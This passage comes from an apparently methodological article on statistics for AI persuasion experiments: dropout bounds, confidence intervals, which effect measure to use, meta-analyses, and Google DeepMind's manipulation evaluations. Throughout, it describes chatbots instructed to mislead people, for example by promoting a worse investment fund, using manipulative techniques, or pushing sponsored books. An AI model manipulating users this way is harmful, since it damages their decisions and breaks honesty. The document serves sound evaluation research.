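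Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method that narrows the range of possible effects by trimming the arm that kept more people. He applied it to a study of an American job-training programme, in which wages were known only for people with jobs. After four years, the worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages ran from −75% to +80%, while Lee's bounds ran from −3.7% to +11.2%.

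Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to each arm. In the AI arm 900 finish, and 360 of them (40%) make the target choice. In the control arm 950 finish, and 95 of them (10%) do. The calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that everyone who would finish in the AI arm would also finish in the control arm. The control arm then contains about 50 extra people who would have quit if they had met the AI.
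2. Remove 50 people who made the target choice from the control arm. That leaves 45 of 900, or 5%, and an effect of 35 points.
3. Put them back and remove 50 people who did not make the target choice. That leaves 95 of 900, or 10.6%, and an effect of 29.4 points.

The effect therefore lies between 29.4 and 35 points, compared with 21.5 to 36.5 under the worst-case bounds. The narrower range applies only to people who would finish the study whichever arm they were assigned to. If people quit because they noticed the chatbot was manipulating them, its effect on everyone assigned to it could be smaller.

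The first step assumes that the treatment affects everyone's participation in the same direction, a requirement that *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) emphasizes. This assumption could fail if a pushy chatbot drives some people away and dull reading material drives away others. If it holds, equal dropout in the two arms means no trimming and no bias. Otherwise, the arms can lose the same number of people but different kinds of people, which can bias the comparison.

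Short experiments usually lose few people, though often more from the AI group. Chen and colleagues were missing outcomes for 1.4% to 2.0% of people who talked to an AI, depending on the model, and 0.25% of the placebo group. In the worst case, this could change the AI's 13.6-point effect on views about the minimum wage by only about 2 points. Dropout was more uneven in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). Of 766 participants, 32 left the conversation meant to debunk a theory, 3 left an irrelevant conversation and nobody left the group that read a list of facts. The researchers replaced each missing final answer with the person's first one, which assumes the conversation had no effect on those who left. With trimming, every effect that had been significant kept its direction, but one confidence interval reached zero.

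People sometimes drop out for reasons other than disliking the AI. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), 8 of 26 dropouts had received no AI message because the software failed to connect. In two of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, dropout was higher with a human persuader than with an AI. The AI was still more persuasive after the data were trimmed to account for this difference.

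Larger losses are harder to dismiss. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice, lost 254 of its 870 participants, or 29%. Dropout did not differ significantly between the arms, but p = 0.064 is weak reassurance. Many who left never had a conversation, which fits the paper's explanation that technical problems caused most of the dropout. For a yes-or-no outcome, losing 29% of both arms would make the worst-case range for the effect 58 points wide. Trimming can also leave a wide range. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, trimming 29.3% of the control group turned an estimate of 15 points into a range from −10 to +31.

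Follow-up surveys lose many people even when the original experiment lost few. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports at most 2.5% missing data straight after the conversations, but 32% to 36% in every arm at follow-up.

### Uneven numbers in the finance experiments

Google DeepMind's finance experiments have behavioural data for 1,020 people who read the cards, 1,144 who talked to the explicitly steered model and 1,145 who talked to the other version of the model. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group and nobody dropped out, group sizes this uneven would occur in about 1 in 100 experiments. The groups were closer in size in the health experiments (1,051 to 1,079) and the public policy experiments (1,192 to 1,218).

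The imbalance is not evidence of a fault. Akbulut and colleagues say they assigned approximately a third of participants to each arm, so the planned numbers may have differed. Chance is also more likely to produce such a spread in at least one of three subject areas than in a single area.

Trimming shows how much it would matter if the two groups had started at the same size and the card group had lost 124 more people than the explicitly steered AI group. Removing 124 people from the AI group leaves both effects in place. The effect on staking the bonus is then between 5.7 and 17.8 points, compared with the original estimate of 10.3, and the effect on strengthened beliefs is between about 27 and 37 points, compared with 32.2.

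### Arms run at different times

Greubel and colleagues recruited 4,198 people for the fund experiment, including those who played advisers and banks. They excluded the 498 who failed a comprehension question twice or didn't finish. The comprehension questions came before the main task, so failing them can't have been a reaction to the advice. Excluding people who failed them limits the results to people who understood the instructions.

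Many of the others left while waiting for a live partner. The human-adviser and bank-chatbot conditions needed live matching, but the neutral-chatbot and no-advice conditions did not. Waiting may have removed impatient people from the human-adviser group, which weakens the comparison between human advisers and the neutral chatbot. It does not affect the main comparison, which is between the neutral chatbot and no advice.

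The timing of the conditions does affect the main comparison. Because of the matching, Greubel and colleagues ran the conditions one after another in April and May 2026, each over one or two weekdays and starting at about the same time of day. The participants available on Prolific changed between sessions:

| | No advice | Neutral chatbot | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Europe | 37.0% | 41.5% | 54.3% |
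| From Africa | 38.3% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Students | 4.3% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Average age | 33.7 | 30.2 | 33.4 |

Adjusting for these and other characteristics barely changed the chatbot's effect, which is reassuring, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

The study did randomize which fund each chatbot promoted, so the 52.8-point gap between the two versions is a randomized comparison. The no-advice group only determines how that gap divides into harmful and helpful uplift. If that group's true error rate had been 41.3% instead of 36.3% on the days the chatbot sessions ran, the harmful uplift would be 24.3 points and the helpful uplift 28.5, which still add up to 52.8. The persuasion rate for the harmful version would fall from 46% to 41%. Running a few no-advice sessions alongside every other condition would have removed this uncertainty.

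### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved an estimate. For the persuasion rate, it is easiest to start from the share who avoid the target choice in each arm:

R = (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

The persuasion rate is 1 − R. R can't be negative and its estimates are lopsided, so statisticians work with its natural logarithm, which has a variance of approximately

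p1 / [n1(1 − p1)] + p0 / [n0(1 − p0)]

Here n1 and n0 are the numbers of people in the two arms. For the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, with about 300 people in each arm:

1. R is 0.344/0.637 = 0.540, and its logarithm is −0.616.
2. The variance is 0.656/(300 × 0.344) + 0.363/(300 × 0.637) = 0.0083, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.091.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives −0.794 and −0.438.
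4. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.45 and 0.65 for R, so the persuasion rate is between about 35% and 55%.

The same data give these approximate intervals for the other measures:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 29.3 points | 22 to 36 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.81 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Odds ratio | 3.35 | 2.4 to 4.7 |
| Persuasion rate | 46% | 35% to 55% |

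The interval for the persuasion rate covers only chance error. If the chatbot may also have turned people away from the worse fund, the rate is a minimum, and it makes sense to report a one-sided limit, as Jun and Lee do when exposure is unknown. The data then suggest, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot misled at least about 37% of the people who would have chosen well without it.

A rare outcome can make an odds ratio less precise but a risk difference more precise. In Google DeepMind's health experiments, about 10% of people gave up bonus money for a trial supply, and the odds ratio for explicit steering is 1.16 (interval 0.87 to 1.53). In finance, more than half staked their bonus, and the odds ratio is 1.52, with a proportionally narrower interval (1.28 to 1.81). But the margin of error on the risk difference is smaller in health (2.6 percentage points) than in finance (4.2 points),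 although the arms are similar in size.

### Several choices by one person

Asking each person to make many choices is cheaper than recruiting more people, but it adds less information than the number of answers suggests. In the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, 180 people worked alone on ten questions each, giving 1,800 answers. Someone who is bad at one question may be bad at others, so the answers are not independent. If m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

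1 + (m − 1)r

A correlation of 0.1 would make the factor 1.9, so the 1,800 answers would give the same precision as about 950 independent ones. Researchers who ignored the correlation would report margins of error more than a quarter too small. They can avoid this by treating each person, rather than each answer, as the independent unit when they calculate standard errors.

Repeated choices are more useful when each person chooses both with and without the AI, because personal differences in carelessness then cancel out. But one conversation can affect the next choice. Someone who notices that a chatbot has misled her may distrust it for the rest of the study. Randomizing the order of the conditions keeps it from favouring one of them, but does not remove the distrust.

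People can also enter a study twice without the researchers intending it. For 75 participants who submitted twice, *Just the Facts* excluded the first submission and kept the second. Of those participants, 58 had already talked to the AI in another part of the study, so their later answers may partly reflect the earlier conversation.

### Asking for opinions beforehand

Much of the variation in final opinions comes from differences that existed before the study. Researchers can remove that part by recording opinions first and adjusting for them. With a correlation of 0.7 between first and final opinions, adjustment cuts the variance by 0.7², or 49%, which improves precision nearly as much as doubling the number of participants. The control arm is still necessary because of regression to the mean. Averaging answers to several questions also reduces noise, and Hackenburg and colleagues used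 the mean of three ratings both before and after each conversation.

In the study by Greubel and colleagues, adjusting for characteristics such as financial literacy and the amount invested reduced the standard error of the harmful effect from 3.6 points to 3.4, about the same gain as recruiting 12% more people. A provisional choice of fund would probably have predicted the final choice better than these characteristics did, but Greubel and colleagues did not ask for one.

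But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent, which would make the AI look weaker. Asking twice also makes the study's purpose easier to guess, which could make the AI look stronger. Researchers can measure the net effect of asking beforehand by doing so for only a random half of each arm and comparing the uplift in the two halves.

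## Comparing studies whose baselines differ

Suppose a bank wants to know how the chatbot that promoted the worse fund would affect its own customers, of whom only 10% choose the worse fund unaided. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the baseline error rate was 36.3%, and the chatbot raised it to 65.6%. To apply that result to its customers, the bank has to assume that something about the effect stays the same when the baseline changes. Each measure comes with a different assumption. In the table, q is the new baseline and θ is the persuasion rate:

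| Measure | What has to stay constant | Error rate with the AI | Prediction for q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | Percentage points added | q + (p1 − p0) | 39% |
| Risk ratio | Multiplication of the error rate | q × p1/p0 | 18% |
| Odds ratio | Multiplication of the odds | odds of q × odds ratio, converted back to a share | 27% |
| Persuasion rate | Share misled among those who would choose well alone | q + θ(1 − q) | 51% |

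At most one of the measures can be the same at every baseline. Depending on the assumption, the chatbot would mislead about 80 or about 410 of every 1,000 customers. All four formulas fit the experiment perfectly, so repeating it with more people from the same population would not help determine which is right.

The same problem arises when readers compare two published studies. A reader who concludes that one AI is more manipulative than another because its odds ratio is larger assumes that the odds ratios would stay the same if the studies had the same baseline.

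Some researchers build such an assumption into their analysis. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 people, on whether warnings protect people from a persuasive AI. The AI moved unwarned people by different amounts on different issues, so the researchers divided each warning's effect by the change among unwarned people. They estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%. This method assumes that a warning removes the same fraction of the AI's effect on every issue, which would be about 2 points where the AI moves people by 4 and about 10 where it moves them by 20. The 32 estimates varied no more than expected by chance, which fits the assumption. The test is weak, though, because the percentage becomes very imprecise on any issue where the AI barely moved unwarned people.

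### The case for each measure

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) argue for the risk difference in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. They consider measures whose overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, which excludes the odds ratio. They prove that, of these measures, only the risk difference can be independent of the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. If it is, researchers applying it to new people need to account only for characteristics that change the size of the effect. With the other measures, they generally also need to account for characteristics that predict how people would choose unaided.

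This argument works less well for shares, because they can't exceed 100%. Colnet and colleagues illustrate the problem with Huitfeldt's example of an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, in which each player has a one-in-six chance of being shot. If nobody would have died of other causes during the trial, the game raises the death rate by 16.7 percentage points. If half would have died anyway, it raises the rate by only 8.3 points, although the gun is just as dangerous.

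The survival ratio, (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), is 5/6 in both populations. The persuasion rate is 1 minus this ratio, so for Russian roulette it is always one in six. For yes-or-no outcomes, Colnet and colleagues therefore accept the survival ratio as the natural measure within a subgroup when a treatment only does harm, and the risk ratio when it only does good. In their example of drugs for high blood pressure, treatment multiplied the risk of a stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a 20% baseline risk and in patients with a 1.5% baseline risk, but it lowered the risk by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

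Huitfeldt and colleagues reach the same recommendation by asking what could keep a measure constant. They imagine hidden "switches", such as a gene that makes penicillin trigger a severe allergic reaction. The survival ratio will be the same in two populations if three conditions hold:

- The treatment never prevents the outcome in anyone.
- The switch is equally common in both populations.
- Having the switch is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome.

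For a manipulative AI, the first condition is the assumption of no backlash, and the switch is whatever makes a person susceptible to the AI. The third condition is doubtful because carelessness may cause both unaided mistakes and susceptibility. Suppose 40 of 100 people are trusting, and a chatbot misleads every trusting person who would otherwise choose well. The persuasion rate then depends on who makes the unaided mistakes:

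| Task | Mistakes without the AI | Persuasion rate if trust is unrelated to mistakes | Persuasion rate if trusting people make the mistakes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 36/90 (40%) | 30/90 (33%) |
| Hard | 50 | 20/50 (40%) | 0/50 (0%) |

In the last column, the hard task leaves the chatbot nobody to mislead, because all the trusting people already choose badly without it.

A constant risk ratio is harder to justify for a harmful AI. It would mean the AI caused the same share of the bad choices in every population, so even a very persuasive AI could mislead almost nobody where unaided mistakes are rare. In medicine, the choice between assuming a constant risk ratio and a constant survival ratio can affect treatment. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient whose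 risk is already 1%, the predicted risk after vaccination is 3.2% if the risk ratio is constant and about 1.003% if the survival ratio is constant.

Huitfeldt and colleagues' reasons for preferring the survival ratio do not all apply to persuasion. One reason is that our ancestors never took penicillin, so natural selection had no chance to remove genes that make it dangerous. This evolutionary reasoning does not extend to susceptibility to a chatbot's arguments. Huitfeldt and colleagues also describe their argument as purely theoretical and call for tests of whether the survival ratio is stable when an intervention raises risk.

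Doi and colleagues defended the odds ratio in 2020, arguing that it does not depend on the baseline. Huitfeldt and colleagues reply that no switch could make it independent of the baseline. In the earlier example of careful and careless people, the odds ratio was 9 in each group but 5.4 in the two combined. If it depended only on how common susceptible people are, combining two groups with the same share of susceptible people would not change it. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that matching populations on the causes of susceptibility guarantees equal odds ratios only if it also makes every other measure equal.

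However, a different mechanism can keep the odds ratio constant, and it may suit persuasion better than it suits allergies. Suppose everyone leans towards one fund or the other, some slightly and some strongly. If these leanings follow a bell-shaped curve known as the logistic distribution, and the chatbot shifts everyone's leaning by the same amount, it multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the curve is centred. Only people near the middle change their choice.

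The choice between the persuasion rate and the odds ratio depends partly on how the AI changes people's minds. The persuasion rate stays constant across baselines if the AI wins over a fixed share of people, however strongly they lean the other way, while the odds ratio stays constant if the AI moves everyone a little.

### A test with two groups of investors

The fund experiment allows a rough test because its two groups of investors had very different baselines. These are the results for the neutrally labelled chatbot when it promoted the worse fund. The last column uses each measure from the smaller investors to predict the error rate among the larger ones:

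| Measure | Up to 66 units | 67 units or more | Predicted error rate, 67 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate | 71.9% | 12.3% | – |
| Raw success rate | 84.2% | 51.6% | – |
| Risk difference | 12.3 points | 39.3 points | 25% |
| Risk ratio | 1.17 | 4.20 | 14% |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 7.6 | 23% |
| Persuasion rate | 44% | 45% | 51% |

The persuasion rate predicts the actual figure of 51.6% almost exactly, while the other measures are off by at least 27 points. The risk difference was small among smaller investors because few of them would have chosen well on their own. Jun and Lee point out that an average effect can be small because few people were open to persuasion or because the message was weak, and that these two causes call for different responses.

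The close match is partly luck. Greubel and colleagues report percentages for these groups but not the number of people in each arm of each group, which the overall results imply was about 120 to 180. At that size, the 95% confidence interval for the persuasion rate is about 7% to 66% among smaller investors and 35% to 53% among larger ones. The groups differ too much on the other three measures for chance to be a likely explanation.

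The experiment's other advisers give a less tidy picture:

| Adviser | Fund promoted | Persuasion rate, up to 66 units | Persuasion rate, 67 units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | worse | 44% | 45% |
| Bank chatbot | worse | 33% | 45% |
| Untrained human | worse | 17% | 20% |
| Neutral chatbot | better | 64% | 59% |
| Bank chatbot | better | 80% | 46% |
| Untrained human | better | 53% | 33% |

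Chance could easily explain the gap between 33% and 45%. It is less likely to explain the gap between 80% and 46% (p is about 0.01 by a rough calculation), although one such result among six comparisons is not very surprising. Even in that comparison, the persuasion rate predicts better than the other measures. The larger investors' persuasion rate predicts that 61% of the smaller investors would choose the better fund, and 86% did. The odds ratio predicts 43%, the risk difference 34% and the risk ratio 30%. The six comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same unadvised people as the control arm.

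The two groups also differ in more than their baselines. Larger investors had higher financial literacy on average, and the worse fund was B for smaller investors but A for larger ones. Comparing the groups when the neutral chatbot promoted the same fund gives a different winner:

| Fund promoted | Measure | Up to 66 units | 67 units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Odds ratio | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| A | Persuasion rate | 64% | 45% |
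| B | Odds ratio | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| B | Persuasion rate | 44% | 59% |

In the second pairing, the odds ratio is the more stable measure. Neither way of pairing the groups isolates the effect of the baseline, because the first also changes which fund the chatbot promotes and the second also changes whether its advice is good or bad. The bank chatbot also fits the second pattern less well. When it promoted A, its odds ratio was 15 for smaller investors and 8 for larger ones, though chance could explain the gap.

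The experiment therefore shows that no single risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio describes the harmful chatbot's effect on both groups. It gives some support to a constant persuasion rate for harmful advice, but it can't establish one.

A better test would assign the baseline at random, by giving some people an easy version of the fund choice and others a hard one, with and without the AI. Suppose the error rates without the AI were 10% on the easy version and 50% on the hard one, and the AI raised the error rate on the hard version to 73%. With the AI, the error rate on the easy version would then be 51% if the persuasion rate were constant, and 23% if the odds ratio were constant. About 200 people in each of the four groups would usually be enough to distinguish these two results.

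Until researchers run such tests, it is sensible to predict outcomes under more than one assumption. Jun and Lee do something similar for a school curriculum reform in China. Because the reform had no randomized control arm, they have to assume how students' answers would have changed without it, and they report results both for equal changes in percentage points and for equal changes in log odds. For the bank with a 10% baseline, using the persuasion rate and the odds ratio gives predictions ranging from 27% to 51%.

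### Reweighting the subgroups

When two populations differ mainly in their mix of people, researchers can avoid assuming that any measure is constant across baselines. Suppose 80% of a bank's customers are smaller investors and 20% are larger ones. If customers in each group behave like the participants in that group, the calculation is:

- Without the chatbot, 0.8 × 71.9 + 0.2 × 12.3 = 60.0% choose the worse fund.
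- With it, 0.8 × 84.2 + 0.2 × 51.6 = 77.7% do.

The uplift is 17.7 points, compared with 29.3 in the experiment. Any other measure can be calculated from the same two rates. For example, the persuasion rate is 17.7/40.0, or 44%.

Colnet and colleagues describe two versions of this method. The first, used here, reweights the error rates in each arm. It works for every measure but requires data on every characteristic that both affects people's choices and differs between the populations. The second reweights the subgroup effects. It requires data on fewer characteristics but doesn't work for the odds ratio. Both versions fail if the new population includes kinds of people who were not in the experiment. For example, reweighting a trial on Prolific offers little basis for predicting how a chatbot would affect people with dementia.

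### Standardised effect sizes

Studies that use different rating scales often report a standardised effect size. The best known is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. If an AI raises average support for a policy by 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 30, then d is 0.2.

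Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units of the scale, but it makes the result depend on how much participants differ from one another. If the researchers had recruited only people with moderate views, the standard deviation might have been 15. The same 6-point shift would then give a d of 0.4, even though the AI moved people no further.

The value of d also depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. Some use the standard deviation that remains after they adjust for people's initial opinions. If initial and final opinions have a correlation of 0.7, this is about 71% of the original standard deviation, so d becomes 1.4 times as large. Averaging answers to several questions can also increase d because it reduces random noise.

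To include yes-or-no choices, researchers often convert an odds ratio with the formula

d = ln(OR) × 0.55

ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that each choice reflects a person's leaning on a hidden scale and that these leanings follow the logistic distribution. An AI that multiplies the odds by OR shifts everyone by ln(OR) on that scale. The distribution's standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, so the shift in standard deviations is ln(OR) divided by 1.81, which is the same as multiplying ln(OR) by about 0.55.

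For the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, the odds ratio of 3.35 has a natural log of 1.21, which multiplied by 0.55 gives a d of 0.67. But a d converted from an odds ratio still depends on the baseline. Here d is 0.4 for smaller investors and 1.1 for larger ones. By a common rule of thumb, the first effect is between small and medium and the second is large, even though the chatbot misled almost the same share of those in both groups who would have chosen well alone.

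### Meta-analyses of AI and human persuaders

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, usually after standardising them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did this for experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders. It included the seven suitable studies found, with 17,422 participants and 12 effects. The average Hedges' g was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

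The interval describes only the average effect, and results differed between studies. An estimated 76% of that variation (the I² statistic) cannot be explained by chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in a new, similar study could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The average near zero therefore does not show that AI and humans are equally persuasive in any particular setting.

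The 12 effects also cover different outcomes, including changes in policy views, intentions to act, ratings of how effective a message seemed, and the compliance rate from the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a study had several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to real changes in belief or behaviour, but some studies had only ratings of the message.

Hölbling and colleagues then tried to explain the disagreement by the AI model, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None of these factors was significant alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, and the list of studies gives good reason to agree. All five effects for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only four effects,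 all for GPT-4, could be used to separate the influence of the model from that of the format. Among those four, the conversations were all about politics and the single messages were all about health. The combined analysis also implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

Other reviews do not settle the question. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, apparently another version of the same analysis, covers eight studies with 20,184 participants and reports an average g of 0.01 and an I² of 65%. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and also found no overall difference, but the AI in those experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis of 60 effects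 from 24 publications, but that analysis covers how AI-generated misinformation affects people's ability to evaluate information, so we can't use it to update the comparison with human persuaders.

The 2025 average is also out of date, because Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025 and the newest model in their data is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, newer models beat both champion debaters and professional canvassers. The paper could combine 16,088 conversations from three experiments without standardising them because all three used the same rating scale and the same kind of control.

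### Differences that no formula removes

Some pairs of studies would not be comparable even with a measure that stayed constant across baselines. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 247 of 404 people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was told to persuade them, compared with 108 of 403 when it only placed those books first. The persuasion rate is 47%, almost the same as the 46% for the chatbot that promoted the worse fund.

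The two chatbots may not have been equally manipulative, because the 47% and 46% have different baselines. The 47% measures what an instruction to persuade adds to a chatbot that already favours certain books by their position. The 46% measures what a persuading chatbot adds to no advice at all. The tasks also differ, because one fund was objectively worse and the sponsored books were not.

Studies that measure different outcomes are just as hard to compare. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In one of its experiments, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for changing behaviour. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.85) but not with the change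 in their behaviour (−0.16). If different strategies change attitudes and behaviour, a shift in opinion can't be converted into a number of signatures.

Differences in delay cause a similar problem. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI retained about 15% of its original effect after five to ten months, and the human persuaders about 5%. A single correction for fading would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. Stakes also matter. People might resist a sales pitch when a pension is at stake that they would accept for a few pence, or they might rely on advice more because the decision frightens them. Exposure can also differ, as Kalla's eight-week experiment showed.

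Researchers can measure how much these differences matter by varying them within one experiment, for example by randomly assigning high or low stakes. Statistical adjustment afterwards cannot replace such an experiment if every high-stakes study also used a different task and control.

### What papers should publish

Hölbling and colleagues excluded four papers that lacked the statistics they needed. They wrote to the researchers but did not receive enough information to include any of the four. Seven papers remained, so missing statistics ruled out more than a third of the papers that had passed the other checks.

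For a yes-or-no choice, four numbers are enough to calculate every basic measure. In the bookshop experiment, they give a risk difference of 34 percentage points, a risk ratio of 2.3, an odds ratio of 4.3 and a persuasion rate of 47% (confidence interval about 39% to 54%). Medical guidelines already recommend reporting both absolute and relative effects, but Colnet and colleagues note that public-health papers mostly report relative ones.

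Studies of AI manipulation would be easier to compare and reuse if each paper published the following:

- **Counts for every arm.** These should include how many people the researchers assigned, how many finished and how many made the target choice. Readers can then check for uneven dropout and choose their own control arm.
- **Exposure.** For each arm, papers should give the number of people who opened the chat, replied and reached the subject the AI was promoting, and how many in each of these groups made the target choice.
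- **Results by subgroup.** The same counts are useful for groups that researchers define before the conversation, such as by age, experience or initial opinion. The control arm's results matter as much as the AI arm's, since they show how the baseline varies.
- **Details of rating scales.** Readers need the average and standard deviation in each arm before and after the conversation, and the correlation between the two sets of answers. The share of people above a cut-off chosen in advance also allows a persuasion rate.
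- **The conditions of the choice.** Papers should state what the control group did, what participants stood to gain or lose, and how long after the conversation they made their choice.

If subgroups are so small that counts might identify someone, researchers can merge neighbouring groups. Anonymized data for each participant are even better, because other researchers can form subgroups that match their own population. In the fund experiment, publishing the number of smaller and larger investors in each arm would have allowed exact calculations instead of rough confidence intervals for the two groups.

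## Comparing AI models

When researchers test several AI models in one experiment with a single control arm, the models rank in the same order whether they are compared by risk difference, risk ratio, odds ratio or persuasion rate. The baseline is the same for every model, so all four measures rise with the share of people who make the target choice after talking to the model.

How far ahead it is does depend on the measure. The persuasion rates of both models have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

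[(pA − p0)/(1 − p0)] / [(pB − p0)/(1 − p0)] = (pA − p0)/(pB − p0)

The ratio of two persuasion rates therefore always equals the ratio of the two risk differences. Odds ratios have no such property. The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues can illustrate this, with the untrained human advisers in the place of a second model. Both promoted the worse fund, and the control arm had no advice:

| Measure | Chatbot | Human advisers | Chatbot's figure divided by the advisers' |
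|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 65.6% | 51.2% | 1.28 |
| Risk difference | 29.3 points | 14.9 points | 1.97 |
| Risk ratio | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| Odds ratio | 3.35 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| Persuasion rate | 46.0% | 23.4% | 1.97 |

The chatbot misled about twice as many people as the advisers did, and only the risk difference and the persuasion rate show this directly. Comparing odds ratios gives a similar answer here, but it can be far off in other cases. If 10% of a control arm make the target choice, 50% do after talking to model B and 90% do after talking to model A, then A's effect in percentage points is twice B's (80 versus 40), but its odds ratio is nine times B's (81 versus 9).

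Raw success rates are enough for the ranking itself, but a claim such as "twice as effective" needs the control arm.

The result also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose researchers test both models on two topics and average the effects:

| Model | Topic with a 50% baseline | Topic with a 5% baseline | Average risk difference | Average odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 7% | 11 points | 1.9 |
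| B | 60% | 15% | 10 points | 2.4 |

Every measure ranks model A first on the left-hand topic and model B first on the right-hand one. But when results are averaged across the topics, A ranks first by risk difference and B ranks first by odds ratio, because the odds ratio gives more weight to changes in a rare outcome. Reporting results separately for each topic avoids this problem.

### Models tested in separate trials

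Developers usually test a new model months after the old one, with new participants and often new materials. The two trials then have different baselines, and the measures can disagree. These figures are invented:

| | Older model's trial | Newer model's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice in the control arm | 20% | 50% |
| Target choice with the AI | 40% | 72% |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 22 points |
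| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Persuasion rate | 25% | 44% |

The newer model looks more manipulative by the risk difference and the persuasion rate, but less manipulative by the two ratios. Choosing between these measures requires assuming that one of them stays constant across baselines, and nobody can check that assumption from these numbers.

Researchers can fix this by adding a reference arm, in which some participants in the new trial talk to the older model. If 75% of them make the target choice, the older model is the more manipulative of the two on this task, whichever measure researchers use. Comparing that 75% with the 40% the same model scored in the earlier trial also shows how much the test itself has changed.

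A reference arm works only if the older model is still available and unchanged. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Google had changed the version of Gemini 2.5 it offered several times in a year, and that some versions were no longer available. An open-weight model, which researchers can download and keep, is a safer reference for a series of trials than one that only its developer can run.

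### Google's safety reports

Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. An alert threshold below each critical level should warn the company when a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

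Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The control group read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures of belief and behaviour. The study found no significant difference between the two models, and the results were not near the alert threshold.

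Google DeepMind's later reports are briefer. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change against a baseline without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again places the model below the threshold. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the newer model had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas. In August, the model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model could influence beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations but stayed below the threshold. It gives no figures and notes that tests may not reveal everything a model can do. The report *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies on the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

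An odds ratio of 3.6 is hard to interpret without the control arm's rate, because it could mean a rise from 5% to 16% or from 50% to 78%. It is also the highest of several noisy estimates, so it is likely to be too high. Two models with the same highest estimate may not be equally manipulative, because they could differ on all the other measures.

The same model's maximum can also differ between trials. In the larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened beliefs in finance, where the cards were weak. The behavioural measures in the 2025 safety report were donations and petitions, which suggests that the report covered public policy and not finance. The framework's entry on manipulation contains no numerical threshold, so readers can't tell from it whether 4.76 would have set off an alert.

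Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss a gradual increase. Five successive gains of 4 points would add up to 20, but each could be mistaken for chance in a study with 400 people per arm. Comparing each model with the flashcards can reveal the increase, provided that the cards and the participants stay much the same.

### What "no significant uplift" leaves open

A study can fail to find a significant difference because two models are equally manipulative or because it had too few participants to tell them apart. The number of people that researchers need in each arm is approximately

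n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

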